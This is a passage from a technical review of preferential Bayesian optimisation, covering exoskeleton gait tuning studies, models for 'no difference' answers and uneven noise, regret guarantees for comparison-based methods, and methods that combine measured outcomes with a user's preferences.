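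Suggestions improved the search in every simulation, but the simulated user derived them from the true utility function. A real wearer may be wrong about a gait they have never tried. The experiments with people always allowed suggestions, so they don't show how much the suggestions helped.

### Searching along lines in six dimensions

CoSpar computes the posterior for every gait on a grid. With ten values for each of six parameters, the grid has a million gaits and the covariance matrix has a trillion entries. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, avoided this with LineCoSpar, which repeats four steps:

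1. Draw a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest estimated utility.
2. Compute the posterior only for evenly spaced points on the line and for the gaits already in the data.
3. Draw a random utility function from this posterior and have the wearer walk with the gait it rates highest.
4. Record the comparison with the previous gait and any suggestion.

With ten points per line, the program handles at most 68 gaits in the 30th trial. The wearer never sees the line, unlike users of Koyama and colleagues' slider.

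LineCoSpar also replaces the probit curve with the more error-tolerant logistic curve, which Tucker and colleagues found to work better. On a test function with three parameters, LineCoSpar found good settings faster than CoSpar. But the methods differed in both the curve and the search, so the test doesn't show which change helped.

In simulations with six parameters and suggestions, LineCoSpar reached high values within about 20 trials. The test was easy because the printed formula for the test functions reduces to a weighted sum of the six parameters, which always has its maximum in a corner of the space.

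The harder test involved six able-bodied people who had never used an exoskeleton. They completed 30 trials in about an hour, while the program varied step length, duration, width and height, and two pelvis angles. The 30 trials gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions, so half the data could have involved gaits the wearer had not tried.

Each subject then compared the recommended gait with four random ones, without knowing that the validation phase had begun. Four subjects preferred the recommended gait every time, one preferred it three times and one only once. If subjects had chosen at random, the recommended gait would have won at least 20 of the 24 comparisons about once in 1,300 times. But a gait that was better than only five sixths of the alternatives would also win 20 of 24 on average, if the wearer made no errors. LineCoSpar therefore found good gaits for most subjects, though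 not necessarily the best ones.

The study also shows why each wearer needs a separate model. Tucker and colleagues fitted a cost function based on the physics of walking to five subjects' choices, used it to predict the sixth's, and repeated this for each subject. It predicted between 62.5% and 100% of the preferences of five of the six subjects, but only 12.5% of those of the other, whose preferences seem to have been the opposite of everyone else's.

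### Mapping the acceptable gaits

A search for one favourite gait reveals little about the rest of the space. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) wanted to know which gaits people find comfortable and why, so they set out to learn the whole utility function. But a program that explores the whole space will repeatedly make people walk in ways that feel unsafe. ROIAL therefore learns the function only over a "region of interest", which excludes gaits the wearer would never want to repeat.

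Comparisons alone can't locate this region, because they don't show whether either gait is acceptable. So after every trial, the wearer also labels the gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". In the model, thresholds b₁ < b₂ < b₃ divide the utility scale into these four categories, and noise can push a gait into the wrong one. A label provides up to 2 bits of information, in addition to the 1 bit from a comparison.

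ROIAL considers only gaits for which

μ(x) + λs(x) > b₁,

where μ and s are the posterior mean and standard deviation, and b₁ is the upper limit of "very bad". In the experiment, λ was 0.45. Suppose b₁ = 0 and a gait has a mean of −0.3. If its standard deviation is 1, the sum is 0.15 and the program may still test it. If answers about similar gaits reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, the sum falls to −0.08 and the program avoids it. Among the remaining gaits, ROIAL picks the one whose label and comparison should provide the most information about f, as in the criterion of Houlsby and colleagues.

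Three able-bodied subjects each completed 30 training trials and 10 validation trials, again without knowing when validation began. With four parameters there were 1,750 possible gaits, so each subject tried less than 2% of them in training. In validation, most predicted labels were within one category of the subject's own. This standard is easy to meet, because a model that always predicted "neutral" would also be within one category unless the subject answered "very bad", and the researchers left out gaits they expected to get that answer.

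The maps showed that all three subjects disliked gaits with the smallest pelvis angles but disagreed about step length and duration. A search for the optimum would probably have missed this.

Li and colleagues report that the labels were very noisy, and suspect that the labels depended on the wearer's experience and the order of the gaits. They had expected labels to be noisier than comparisons, because the wearer has to remember all the earlier gaits to label consistently. By using labels to learn which gaits are acceptable, ROIAL reintroduces some of the problems of rating scales. None of the three studies included people with paraplegia, whose preferences may well be different.

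### When the judge feels no difference

CoSpar and LineCoSpar let the wearer answer "no preference", but then add nothing to the data. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, treat this answer as evidence that the two utilities are close. Their model uses a just-noticeable difference, γ. If the perceived gap between the new option and the previous one is between −γ and γ, the user reports no difference. For a true gap d,

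P(new option preferred) = Φ((d − γ) / (√2σ)),

P(previous option preferred) = Φ((−d − γ) / (√2σ)),

and "no difference" has the remaining probability. With γ = 0 this is the ordinary probit likelihood. The table uses γ = 0.5 and √2σ = 1.

| True gap | New preferred | No difference | Previous preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 1 | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| 2 | 93% | 6% | 1% |

Discarding "no difference" answers can lose useful information. If two options have independent N(0, 1) utilities, the difference between their utilities has a variance of 2 before the wearer answers. Under the same settings, a definite preference reduces this variance to 1.07, while an answer of "no difference" reduces it to 0.70.

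Like CoSpar, the method compares each option only with the previous one, but it does so because producing an option can take as many resources as judging it. If each uses one unit, a budget of 60 units allows 20 questions about two new options or 30 questions that reuse the last one. In simulations, reusing the last option worked best when producing and judging took similar resources.

Erarslan and colleagues then tested how much the threshold matters, using a simulated user whose answers followed the three-answer model. The table gives the regret of the final recommendation after 30 rounds, averaged over 30 runs. EUBO also had to reuse the previous option.

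| Function | Share of "no difference" for random pairs | EUBO | New method, γ fixed at 0 | New method, γ learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 21% | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Six-hump camel | 34% | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Bohachevsky | 11% | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Levy13 | 17% | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.011 |
| Bukin6 | 10% | 0.126 | 0.155 | 0.115 |
| Cross-Tray | 20% | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.150 |
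| Ackley | 21% | 0.149 | 0.163 | 0.093 |

Learning γ reduced regret by 15% to 75% compared with fixing it at zero, and the advantage over every rival was statistically significant on all functions except Cross-Tray. These figures are probably close to the best case, since the simulated user had exactly the kind of threshold the model assumes. EUBO did best when the user always stated a preference.

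Erarslan and colleagues also tried the method on three operators of a machine that makes plant-based meat. Producing a sample at each new setting took 5 to 10 minutes, and the operators had to judge it while it was warm. After 30 rounds, all three were satisfied with the recommended setting, and none found a better one by hand in one to four attempts. The study had no control group, so it shows the method is practical but not that it beats an experienced operator.

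In this task, the operators sometimes couldn't choose between two samples because they were bad in different ways. The threshold model treats such samples as about equally good, but the operator may not know how to weigh one fault against another. *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* raises a similar problem and leaves support for an "I do not know" answer to future work.

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and published in October 2026) offers some evidence that people use "no difference" and "I don't know" differently. Its 360 online participants guided a program that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs, using one of six interfaces. All six offered "I don't know", but only some allowed ties. In the summary task, people who had to rank the options without ties chose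 "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could declare ties. People who see no difference but cannot declare a tie therefore seem to sometimes answer "I don't know" instead, which gives the model less information.

Ou and colleagues recommend an interface that lets people rank several options, declare ties and show how far apart the options are, but the evidence for it is mixed. For photographs, it led to significantly higher estimated utilities than the other interfaces. They claim the same for summaries, but their table shows no significant difference from the other two ranking interfaces, and the estimate for pairs is higher. The rating interfaces also used a different optimiser from the others, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the interface from that of the optimiser.

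### Judges who know some options better than others

The probit likelihood assumes the same noise everywhere, but a chemist who knows sugars well may compare two of them easily and struggle with two alcohols. Sinaga, Martinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Heteroscedastic Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Informative Noise Distributions*, ask the user for "anchors", which are options they can judge reliably. The noise variance at x is then

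σ²(x) = a · exp(−p(x)),

where a is a constant and p(x) is an estimate of how densely the anchors lie around x. The probability of choosing x over y becomes Φ((f(x) − f(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

With a = 1, a density of 2.3 gives a variance of 0.1, and a density of zero gives a variance of 1. For a utility gap of 1, the chemist would pick the better option 99% of the time among familiar molecules and 76% of the time among unfamiliar ones.

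To avoid hard questions, the program also subtracts a noise penalty from the acquisition function. Suppose two candidates have expected improvements of 0.30 and 0.25 and noise standard deviations of 1 and 0.32. With a penalty of 0.1 times the standard deviation, their scores are 0.20 and 0.22, so the program selects the second candidate, which is easier to judge.

Sinaga and colleagues report consistent improvements over constant noise on synthetic examples. The penalty seems reasonable for a chemist who needs a reliable result, but less so for an artist looking for something new, whose best option may be unfamiliar. The formula also depends on units. If a single slider runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the density of 2.3 becomes 0.23, and the familiar region goes from having a tenth of the noise variance to about four fifths of it. The inputs therefore need to be scaled carefully.

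Noise can also depend on who gives the answer. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) applies this to tuning an automated car with five parameters, which control how strongly it avoids sharp acceleration, braking, cornering and jerks. Asking passengers is slow and bad settings are unpleasant for them, so the researchers used recordings of human drivers to build a "virtual decision maker" that prefers driving styles similar to theirs. They started the search with 243 of its comparisons but treated them as much noisier than the passenger's answers, so that the passenger can overrule it with few answers. For example, if √2σ is 1 for the passenger and 10 for the virtual decision maker, and two settings differ in utility by 1, the model gives the passenger an 84% chance of choosing the better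 one and the virtual decision maker only 54%.

The test used recordings of 22 laps of a 2.4 km track in five driving styles, and no passengers took part. Four styles formed the virtual judge, and the fifth formed a simulated passenger. In one run, the new method reached a level of regret after one comparison that the standard method needed about 60 to reach. The new method also did better on average over five runs and mostly avoided extreme speeds.

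These results show that advice from similar drivers helps when the passenger wants to be driven the way people drive. A real passenger might want something else. The simulation also left out carsickness, forgetting the previous lap and hesitating between two styles.

### When the judge changes their mind

Ou and colleagues argue that people may change their objective during a search, even when they only compare pairs. An artist looking for a shiny surface might see a matt one and decide to look for that instead. The usual model has a single fixed f, so it treats later answers that contradict earlier ones as noise. The study didn't test this argument, since it didn't repeat early questions later in the session to see whether the answers had changed.

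Detecting a change of mind by repeating questions would take many questions. A user who chooses one option with a fixed probability of 90% gives two different answers to the same question 18% of the time, so one reversal is weak evidence that their preference has changed. In LineCoSpar's worst result, the subject who rejected the recommended gait in three of four comparisons may have changed their mind, or the search may have failed.

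Experience could also shift preferences. In the ROIAL study, step duration and pelvis roll seemed to matter most to the two experienced wearers, while pelvis pitch mattered most to the novice. With only three people, the difference could equally come from individual taste.

One remedy is to give old answers less weight. If every answer loses 5% of its weight per trial, 30 answers count for about as much as 16 fresh ones, which wastes much of the data if the user's preferences haven't changed. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) learns from the data how quickly old observations should fade. In simulations, the learned rate was close to the true one and made predictions more accurate late in the session. However, this rate applies to a model of how the user's body responds to a robot, not to what the user wants, and the simulated users answered 1,000 preference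 questions.

People may also choose an option for reasons other than liking it. In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024), participants picked which of several proposed solutions the program should evaluate. One participant picked a solution they expected to be bad "to stop it getting recommended". This did little harm because the system didn't use the choice to estimate quality. In preferential Bayesian optimisation, the program would have recorded the choice as a preference for that solution.

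*Sampling Humans for Optimizing Preferences in Coloring Artwork* (2019) reports a related complaint from testers of a colouring program, who asked why the winner always stayed on the screen. Some felt finished before the fixed number of questions ran out, while others wanted to continue. Bored users might well answer carelessly, which would break the assumption of constant noise.

The forced choice is the only assumption behind the probit likelihood for which these studies provide both evidence from people and an estimate of its effect on performance. The machine operators reported no difference in two to four of their 29 comparisons, or 7% to 14%. In simulations on Branin and Levy13, modelling the threshold became important at a rate of about 10%, so it might help judges like these a little or a fair amount. The effects of ignoring changing objectives and uneven noise in human sessions are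 still unknown. LineCoSpar ignored both and discarded every "no preference" answer, yet its wearers chose the recommended gait in 20 of 24 blind comparisons. In a session of about an hour, these simplifications evidently don't prevent a useful result for most people.

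## Guarantees on the number of comparisons, 2024–2025

Most exoskeleton wearers liked their final gait, but there was no guarantee that a longer session would have found the best one. Astudillo and colleagues' proof that qEUBO converges covers only a finite set of options. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first guarantee for continuous options, such as the artist's slider settings, and a 2025 result improved the guaranteed convergence rate.

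### Regret and information gain

The guarantees concern cumulative regret, the usual measure for duelling bandits. If x* is the best option, and comparison t shows xₜ and xₜ′, the cumulative regret after T comparisons is

R_T = Σₜ [f(x*) − (f(xₜ) + f(xₜ′))/2].

If the best option has a utility of 1 and a comparison shows options with utilities of 0.8 and 0.4, that comparison adds their average shortfall, 0.4, to the regret. Both options count because the user has to experience both. *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2023) controls the regret of only one of the two options, because its method draws the other at random.

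If R_T grows more slowly than T, the average regret R_T/T falls to zero. The best option shown is at least as good as the average, so its simple regret also falls to zero. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2010) note this for numerical measurements in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. With comparisons, the program can't observe which option is best. But if it chose its recommendation at random from the 2T options shown, its expected simple regret would be exactly R_T/T.

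Low simple regret doesn't imply low cumulative regret. *HapBO* (2026) gives an example with two options and numerical measurements. The simple regret of the best option tried is zero once the program has tried the better one, but the program keeps returning to the worse one, so cumulative regret grows in proportion to T.

How fast regret can fall depends on the kernel. Srinivas and colleagues measure this with the maximum information gain, γ_T, which is the most that T noisy measurements could reveal about f:

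γ_T = max ½ log det(I + K/τ²),

where K holds the kernel values between the measured points, τ² is the noise variance and the maximum runs over all choices of T points.

Suppose the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1. If all options are unrelated, measuring a new one yields half a bit, so 100 measurements of different options yield 50 bits. If all options have the same utility, 100 measurements yield only ½ log₂ 101, or 3.3 bits, because later measurements mostly repeat earlier ones. Smooth kernels lie between these extremes. For the squared-exponential kernel with d sliders, γ_T grows like (log T)^(d+1), so new measurements soon add little information.

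### Keeping every plausible function

Xu and colleagues assume that f has a norm of at most B, instead of giving it a Gaussian process prior. The norm measures how sharply a function varies relative to the kernel. The smallest possible norm of a function with values z at a finite set of points is the square root of zᵀK⁻¹z. The model of Chu and Ghahramani penalises the same quantity but doesn't put a hard limit on it. With the earlier one-slider kernel (variance 1, lengthscale 0.2) and B = 1, the utilities of two settings can differ by at most 0.48 if the settings are 0.1 apart, and by at most 1.38 if they are 0.5 apart.

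Their method, POP-BO, repeats four steps:

1. Among the functions within the limit, find the one that gives the user's answers the highest probability under the Bradley–Terry model.
2. Keep every function whose log-likelihood is within a margin β of that maximum. These functions form the confidence set.
3. Take the newer option from the last comparison as the reference, and find the option that could beat it by the most under any function in the set.
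4. Ask the user to compare the two.

Suppose a user has compared x with y ten times and preferred x seven times. If we ignore the limit B, the most likely utility gap is ln(7/3), or 0.85. With β = 1, the confidence set contains every gap from −0.08 to 1.91. If y is the reference, x therefore gets a score of 1.91, although it may be slightly worse than y.

The proof relies on this optimism. As long as the true f is in the set, the chosen option's largest possible lead over the reference is at least as large as the best option's true lead. The chosen option's regret therefore can't exceed the error in its estimated lead. A bad choice requires a large error, and the information gain limits how often large errors can occur. Because each reference is the previous option, the references have almost the same regret as the new options, so the bound covers both.

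For the squared-exponential kernel, Xu and colleagues prove that the cumulative regret R_T after T comparisons grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to powers of log T. The bound on average regret therefore falls like T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many comparisons.

The guaranteed recommendation is the new option whose lead in its comparison the program could estimate most precisely. The rule ignores estimated utility, but every new option looked like the most promising one when the program chose it, so one with little uncertainty must be close to the best. In the tests on standard functions, Xu and colleagues instead recommended the maximum of the most likely function. This worked better, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

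### Tests of the optimistic method

The table shows the simple regret after 30 comparisons with a simulated user whose errors followed the Bradley–Terry model. Xu and colleagues averaged 30 runs and divided each function by its standard deviation.

| Function | Duelling Thompson sampling | qEUBO | Hallucination believer | POP-BO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| Branin | 1.35 | 0.71 | 2.20 | 0.31 |
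| Bukin | 1.45 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Cross-in-Tray | 1.56 | 2.03 | 1.79 | 1.38 |
| Eggholder | 3.08 | 3.11 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Holder Table | 3.21 | 3.20 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| Levy13 | 2.36 | 1.06 | 1.29 | 0.35 |

POP-BO had the lowest average on six of the seven functions. Its leads over the runner-up on Cross-in-Tray, Eggholder and Holder Table are within about one standard error, so they could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues also chose POP-BO's lengthscale using randomly sampled data from each function, which wouldn't be available in a session with a real user.

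The hallucination believer did worse here than in its original tests, where the user almost never made a mistake. In a simulation with seven parameters, its recommendations got worse after about 50 comparisons. Xu and colleagues think this happened because the method relied too heavily on noisy answers, which fits the earlier concern about replacing the incumbent after a single loss.

In a simulation of room heating and ventilation, qEUBO made slightly better recommendations than POP-BO but had almost twice the cumulative regret. POP-BO may be preferable there, since the occupant experiences every setting tried.

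The margin β is the weak link between the theorem and these results. The proof requires

β ≥ √(32tB² ln(π²t²N / 6δ)),

where t is the number of answers, δ is the allowed chance of failure and N is the number of functions needed to approximate all the allowed ones. Each answer can change the difference in log-likelihood between two allowed functions by at most 2B. For a 95% guarantee, the required margin is larger than the total possible difference until t reaches 102, whatever B is and even if N is 1. A program with the proven margin would therefore learn nothing from the first 101 answers.

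In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used β = √t, which is 5.5 after 30 comparisons. The proof would require a β of almost 600 with B = 6, their usual limit for the test functions. The experiments support optimism with the smaller margin, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

### Eliminating options in rounds

Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024), in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*, proved a bound of order γ_T√T for a method that picks a promising option and its strongest competitor together. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, improved this to √(γ_T·T), apart from logarithmic factors. Their method divides the session into rounds, each with three steps:

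1. Repeatedly ask about the pair of remaining options whose comparison is most uncertain according to the kernel.
2. At the end of the round, fit the Bradley–Terry model to that round's answers.
3. Permanently remove any option that, even on an optimistic estimate, has less than a 50% chance of beating some other remaining option.

Within a round, the program chooses questions using the kernel but not the answers. The maximum-variance rule in the 2007 material gallery did poorly partly because it ignored the answers, but here the program uses them between rounds. Fixing a round's questions in advance simplifies the statistics, because the proof would need confidence intervals wider by a factor of about √γ_T if earlier answers in the round influenced later questions.

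The rates are easiest to compare for the Matérn kernel, a common alternative to the squared-exponential kernel that allows rougher functions. Its parameter ν sets the smoothness, and γ_T grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)). The table shows how cumulative regret grows for ν = 2.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, under the general forms of the three bounds that Kayal and colleagues compare.

| Sliders | Xu and colleagues | Pásztor and colleagues | Kayal and colleagues |
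|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.88 | T^0.67 | T^0.58 |
| 2 | T^0.96 | T^0.79 | T^0.64 |
| 6 | No guarantee | No guarantee | T^0.77 |

"No guarantee" means the exponent is above 1, so the bound allows the average regret to grow. Xu and colleagues' own theorem for Matérn kernels is even more restrictive, requiring ν above 6 for two sliders and above 31 for six.

With six sliders, Kayal and colleagues' result implies that halving the final error takes about 21 times as many comparisons, or about four times as many with the smoother squared-exponential kernel. Both figures ignore logarithmic factors.

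Kayal and colleagues' rates match the best possible ones for noisy numerical measurements. For one slider, *Tight Regret Bounds for Bayesian Optimization in One Dimension* (2018) gives a lower limit on regret of T^((ν+1)/(2ν+1)), taken from *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2017). This is T^0.58 when ν = 2.5. The final error also falls as T^(−ν/(2ν+d)), the rate that *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) proves for numerical measurements.

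This doesn't quite prove that the rate is the best possible for comparisons. A program that receives two noisy numbers can work out which is larger, so learning from comparisons takes at least half as many questions as learning from numbers. But the lower bound for noisy numbers assumes normal noise, while the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise, so Kayal and colleagues call the match informal.

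### What one-bit answers cost

A one-bit answer can be nearly as useful as a number because noise makes most of the number's digits uninformative.

If a user could report the perceived margin between two options, which is the true gap plus logistic noise, each report would provide Fisher information of 1/3 about the gap. Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely data determine a quantity. If the user only says which option they prefer, it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that they choose the first option. For two equally good options this is 1/4, so a choice provides three quarters as much information as a numerical report. With normal noise, the share is 2/π, or about 64%.

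The loss is much larger when the options differ a lot. The quantity p(1 − p) is also the slope of the logistic curve, which flattens as the gap grows. The next table shows how many answers it takes to estimate a gap as precisely as one answer does when the options are equal.

| Utility gap | Chance of picking the better option | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38 |
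| 10 | 99.995% | 5,507 |

The proofs describe this loss with a constant κ, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope that any pair can produce. If f ranges from −5 to 5, κ is about 22,000. Kayal and colleagues report that the bound of Pásztor and colleagues contains κ².

Elimination removes κ from the rate because the program discards the bad options and then compares only good ones. After a long enough first round, every remaining pair has a win probability between 25% and 75%, so 1 divided by the slope is less than 6. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) reaches a similar result without rounds and for more general utility functions. The main term of its bound depends only on the slope at the best option, which is 1/4, and κ appears only in a term that grows more slowly with T.

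But κ still determines how long the first round has to be. Kayal and colleagues' guarantee applies only to sessions of at least T₀ comparisons, and they give a formula for T₀. With 100 options, utilities between −1 and 1, a 95% guarantee and the method's free parameter λ set to 1, T₀ is more than two billion. With utilities between −5 and 5, it is more than 10²³. These figures reflect the cautious constants in the proof, and in simulations the method works after far fewer comparisons.

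### Sessions of 20 to 100 questions

Even without T₀, the rates are largely uninformative for short sessions. Kayal and colleagues bound the amount by which the best option's chance of beating the recommended one exceeds 50%, which is at most 0.5. If every hidden constant is 1, √(γ_T/T) is about 21 with six sliders, the squared-exponential kernel and 100 comparisons, so the bound holds for any recommendation, including a random one.

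The method also adapts slowly in a session as short as 100 questions. Its rule divides them into rounds of 10, 32, 57 and 1, so the program discards options only after questions 10, 42, 99 and 100. For the first 10 questions, it picks the most uncertain pairs from the entire space. *HapBO* deliberately accepts a poor worst case for cumulative regret because its users judge campaigns of 8 to 30 measurements by the best result, and the same reasoning applies to the artist.

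The guarantees also assume that the user has one fixed utility function, answers according to the Bradley–Terry model and never declares a tie, and that the program uses the right kernel. These assumptions matter more for elimination than for most methods, because the program can never bring back an option it has removed. If the artist's aim changes halfway through, or if the assumed lengthscale is too long, the program may already have removed the best option. Xu and colleagues suggest doubling the limit B whenever the answers look too improbable under its current value, but a short session offers few chances to detect this.

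Kayal and colleagues compared their method with that of Pásztor and colleagues on artificial functions and on restaurant ratings from Yelp. The options in the Yelp test were 275 restaurants, each described by 32 numbers derived from the text of its reviews. The ratings came from real people, but the choices were simulated from those ratings. Kayal and colleagues' method had lower regret throughout the tests. Its regret was high at first and dropped sharply at the ends of rounds.

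Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran a longer test, with 30 options and 2,000 rounds. Their method and that of Kayal and colleagues had similar regret, and both did better than POP-BO and the method of Pásztor and colleagues. Thirty options form only 435 pairs, so 2,000 rounds are enough to ask about every pair four times. At the banner designers' pace of 4.2 seconds per choice, the session would take more than two hours. Neither test included qEUBO, so they don't show whether elimination would beat it in a session of ordinary length.

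## Preferences combined with measurements, 2022–2026

The methods described so far learn about an option only from the user's choices, but many experiments also return measurements. A crash simulation, for example, gives a car's weight and several measures of damage. An engineer still has to decide how much extra weight to accept for a safer car. The method needs the engineer's comparisons only to learn this trade-off, because the simulation provides the rest.

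### One model for outcomes, another for utility

*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, which introduced EUBO, splits the problem into two functions. An outcome function y(x) gives the measurements for a design x, and a utility function f(y) gives their value to the user. The aim is to find the design with the highest f(y(x)).

One of its test problems is to design the front of a car by choosing the thicknesses of five reinforcing parts. The three outcomes are the car's mass, its acceleration during a crash and how far the crash pushes the toe board into the cabin. Each outcome has a score from 0 to 1, and higher is better, so a light car has a high mass score.

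Lin and colleagues simulated two kinds of user for this problem. The first multiplies three curved scores, so a car must do reasonably well on all three. The second adds three scores and gives the most weight to intrusion until it reaches a threshold of 0.8. The table applies both formulas to two invented cars.

| Car | Mass score | Acceleration score | Intrusion score | Utility, product | Utility, sum |
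|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 3.5 |

The first user prefers A and the second prefers B, so no amount of crash testing can determine which car is better.

A Gaussian process with several outputs models y(x) from the measurements. A second Gaussian process models f from comparisons, using the probit likelihood and the Laplace approximation as before, but its inputs are the outcomes rather than the thicknesses. The user can therefore compare outcomes that no experiment has produced. For example, an engineer can say whether a mass score of 0.7 with an intrusion score of 0.5 is better than 0.5 with 0.7, even if nobody has simulated either car. In ordinary preferential Bayesian optimisation (PBO), the engineer would have to wait for both simulations before answering.

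The method alternates between experiments and questions:

1. Run a batch of experiments and fit the outcome model.
2. Ask the user a series of comparisons and update the utility model after each answer.
3. Choose the next batch of designs by their expected improvement in utility, averaged over the uncertainty in both models.

At the end, the user picks a favourite from all the designs measured.

### Which hypothetical outcomes to ask about

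The simplest approach is to ask about any combination of scores between the lowest and highest possible values. But many of these combinations are impossible, such as an extremely light car with almost no intrusion, and questions about them waste the user's time.

Lin and colleagues therefore draw a random outcome function from the posterior before each question. They treat this function as the truth and find the pair of designs whose predicted outcomes have the highest EUBO. The user sees only the outcomes. As the experiments reduce the uncertainty about y(x), the draws become more alike, and more of the questions involve combinations of outcomes that a real car could achieve.

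They also derive a variant from a one-step calculation in which the user answers one question, the program runs one more experiment, and the user receives the best design measured. The exact calculation would take minutes per question. When the outcomes are independent, their approximation draws one random number per outcome and applies it to every design. For example, if the number for mass is 1, every design is assigned a mass one standard deviation above its predicted mean.

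### Results with simulated users

The car search started with 16 designs. Each of three rounds then added 25 comparisons and 8 designs, for a total of 75 comparisons and 40 designs. The simulated user chose the worse option 10% of the time.

On the car problem and three others, both versions of the method found better designs than PBO and a standard multi-objective method with no preference model. Only a search given the true utility function did better. Questions drawn from the full range of scores generally led to worse designs than questions about plausible outcomes.

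The PBO baseline could compare only designs that had already been measured, and it modelled utility directly from the design parameters. Replacing its Thompson sampling with EUBO made little difference, so the advantage probably comes from the outcome model, the hypothetical questions or both, but the tests don't separate their effects.

Lin and colleagues also tried asking all 75 questions after the first batch of experiments, so that the user could leave. This didn't significantly change the final utility of their methods, but PBO did much worse because its user could judge only the initial designs.

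The number of questions and the error rate came from pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta. The participants made mistakes about 10% of the time. They took 8 to 13 seconds on average for each comparison, with four to nine outcomes to consider, which is two to three times as long as the banner designers took to choose between images. At this pace, 75 comparisons take 10 to 16 minutes, which is short if each batch of experiments takes days.

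Hypothetical questions work only if the user can judge an option from its measurements. An engineer can do this with crash scores, but an exoskeleton wearer can't tell from a list of joint angles whether a gait will be comfortable.

### Assuming a shape for the utility

A Gaussian process makes few assumptions about how the user trades off outcomes, so it may need many answers. Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning*, instead assume the Chebyshev formula,

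f(y) = min(y₁/w₁, …, y_L/w_L),

where L is the number of outcomes and the weights w are positive and sum to 1. Utility depends only on the outcome that falls furthest short relative to its weight. With weights of 0.3 for mass and 0.7 for intrusion, a car that scores 0.6 and 0.7 has ratios of 2 and 1, so its utility is 1. Making it lighter adds nothing until the intrusion score improves.

A weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose three designs score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). For any weights that sum to one, the compromise has a weighted sum of 0.45, and at least one of the extreme designs has 0.5 or more. Under the Chebyshev formula with equal weights, the compromise has a utility of 0.9 and the extremes have zero.

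The program uses the probit likelihood to learn the weights from comparisons. The user can also make an "improvement request" by naming the outcome that most needs to improve. If a car scores 0.6 on both mass and intrusion and the user asks for less intrusion, intrusion must have the smaller ratio and therefore the larger weight. The program chooses its questions by how much information they should provide about the weights, using the criterion of Houlsby and colleagues.

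Ozaki and colleagues also give requests a probit likelihood, based on how steeply utility rises with each outcome. Under the Chebyshev formula, this slope is 1/w for the outcome that limits utility and zero for the others. No weight exceeds 1, so the limiting outcome's slope is at least 1 higher than the others, while they set the noise to 0.1. The model therefore gives mistaken requests almost no probability, and a single one could rule out the correct weights. The simulated users had the same noise setting, so the tests don't show how much harm a mistaken request would do.

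In those tests, the method had lower regret than both an earlier preference-based method and a search for all the efficient trade-offs. It usually did about as well as a search given the true weights. The exception was an image classifier with ten outcomes, one for the accuracy on each class, where the search given the weights did better. Each result is an average of only 10 runs, and the simulated user's utility had exactly the form the method assumes.

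With this formula, an answer about one pair of outcomes also gives information about every other pair. With ten outcomes, only nine numbers are unknown, and a few tens of comparisons and requests were enough to estimate them well. But more answers can't correct a formula with the wrong shape. Suppose a user prefers both (0.49, 1) and (1, 0.49) to (0.5, 0.5), because a tiny loss on one outcome brings a large gain on the other. The first preference requires w₁ < w₂ and the second requires w₂ < w₁, so no weights fit both.

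The Gaussian process of Lin and colleagues can represent this user, as well as someone who wants a material that is neither too stiff nor too flexible. The Chebyshev formula can't represent the second person because it never penalises a higher score. Ozaki and colleagues tried a compromise, a Gaussian process that favours functions in which higher scores never reduce utility. When the true utility was a sum of smooth curves, the Chebyshev version did no better than this more flexible one. Assuming a formula therefore seems sensible when the user can answer only a few questions and clearly wants higher scores on every measure, but the flexible model is safer when 75 comparisons are available.

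### An expert's comparisons as a cheaper source

Sometimes the program can measure the objective f directly, but each measurement is expensive. A materials scientist may have a good idea which of two alloys is stronger without testing either. Here f is a physical quantity, and the scientist's judgement is noisy evidence about it.

In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization*, Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski (2026) combine measurements and comparisons in one posterior. It is proportional to the Gaussian process prior multiplied by a normal density for each measurement and a probit factor for each comparison. They approximate the posterior with the normal distribution that maximises a lower bound on the evidence.

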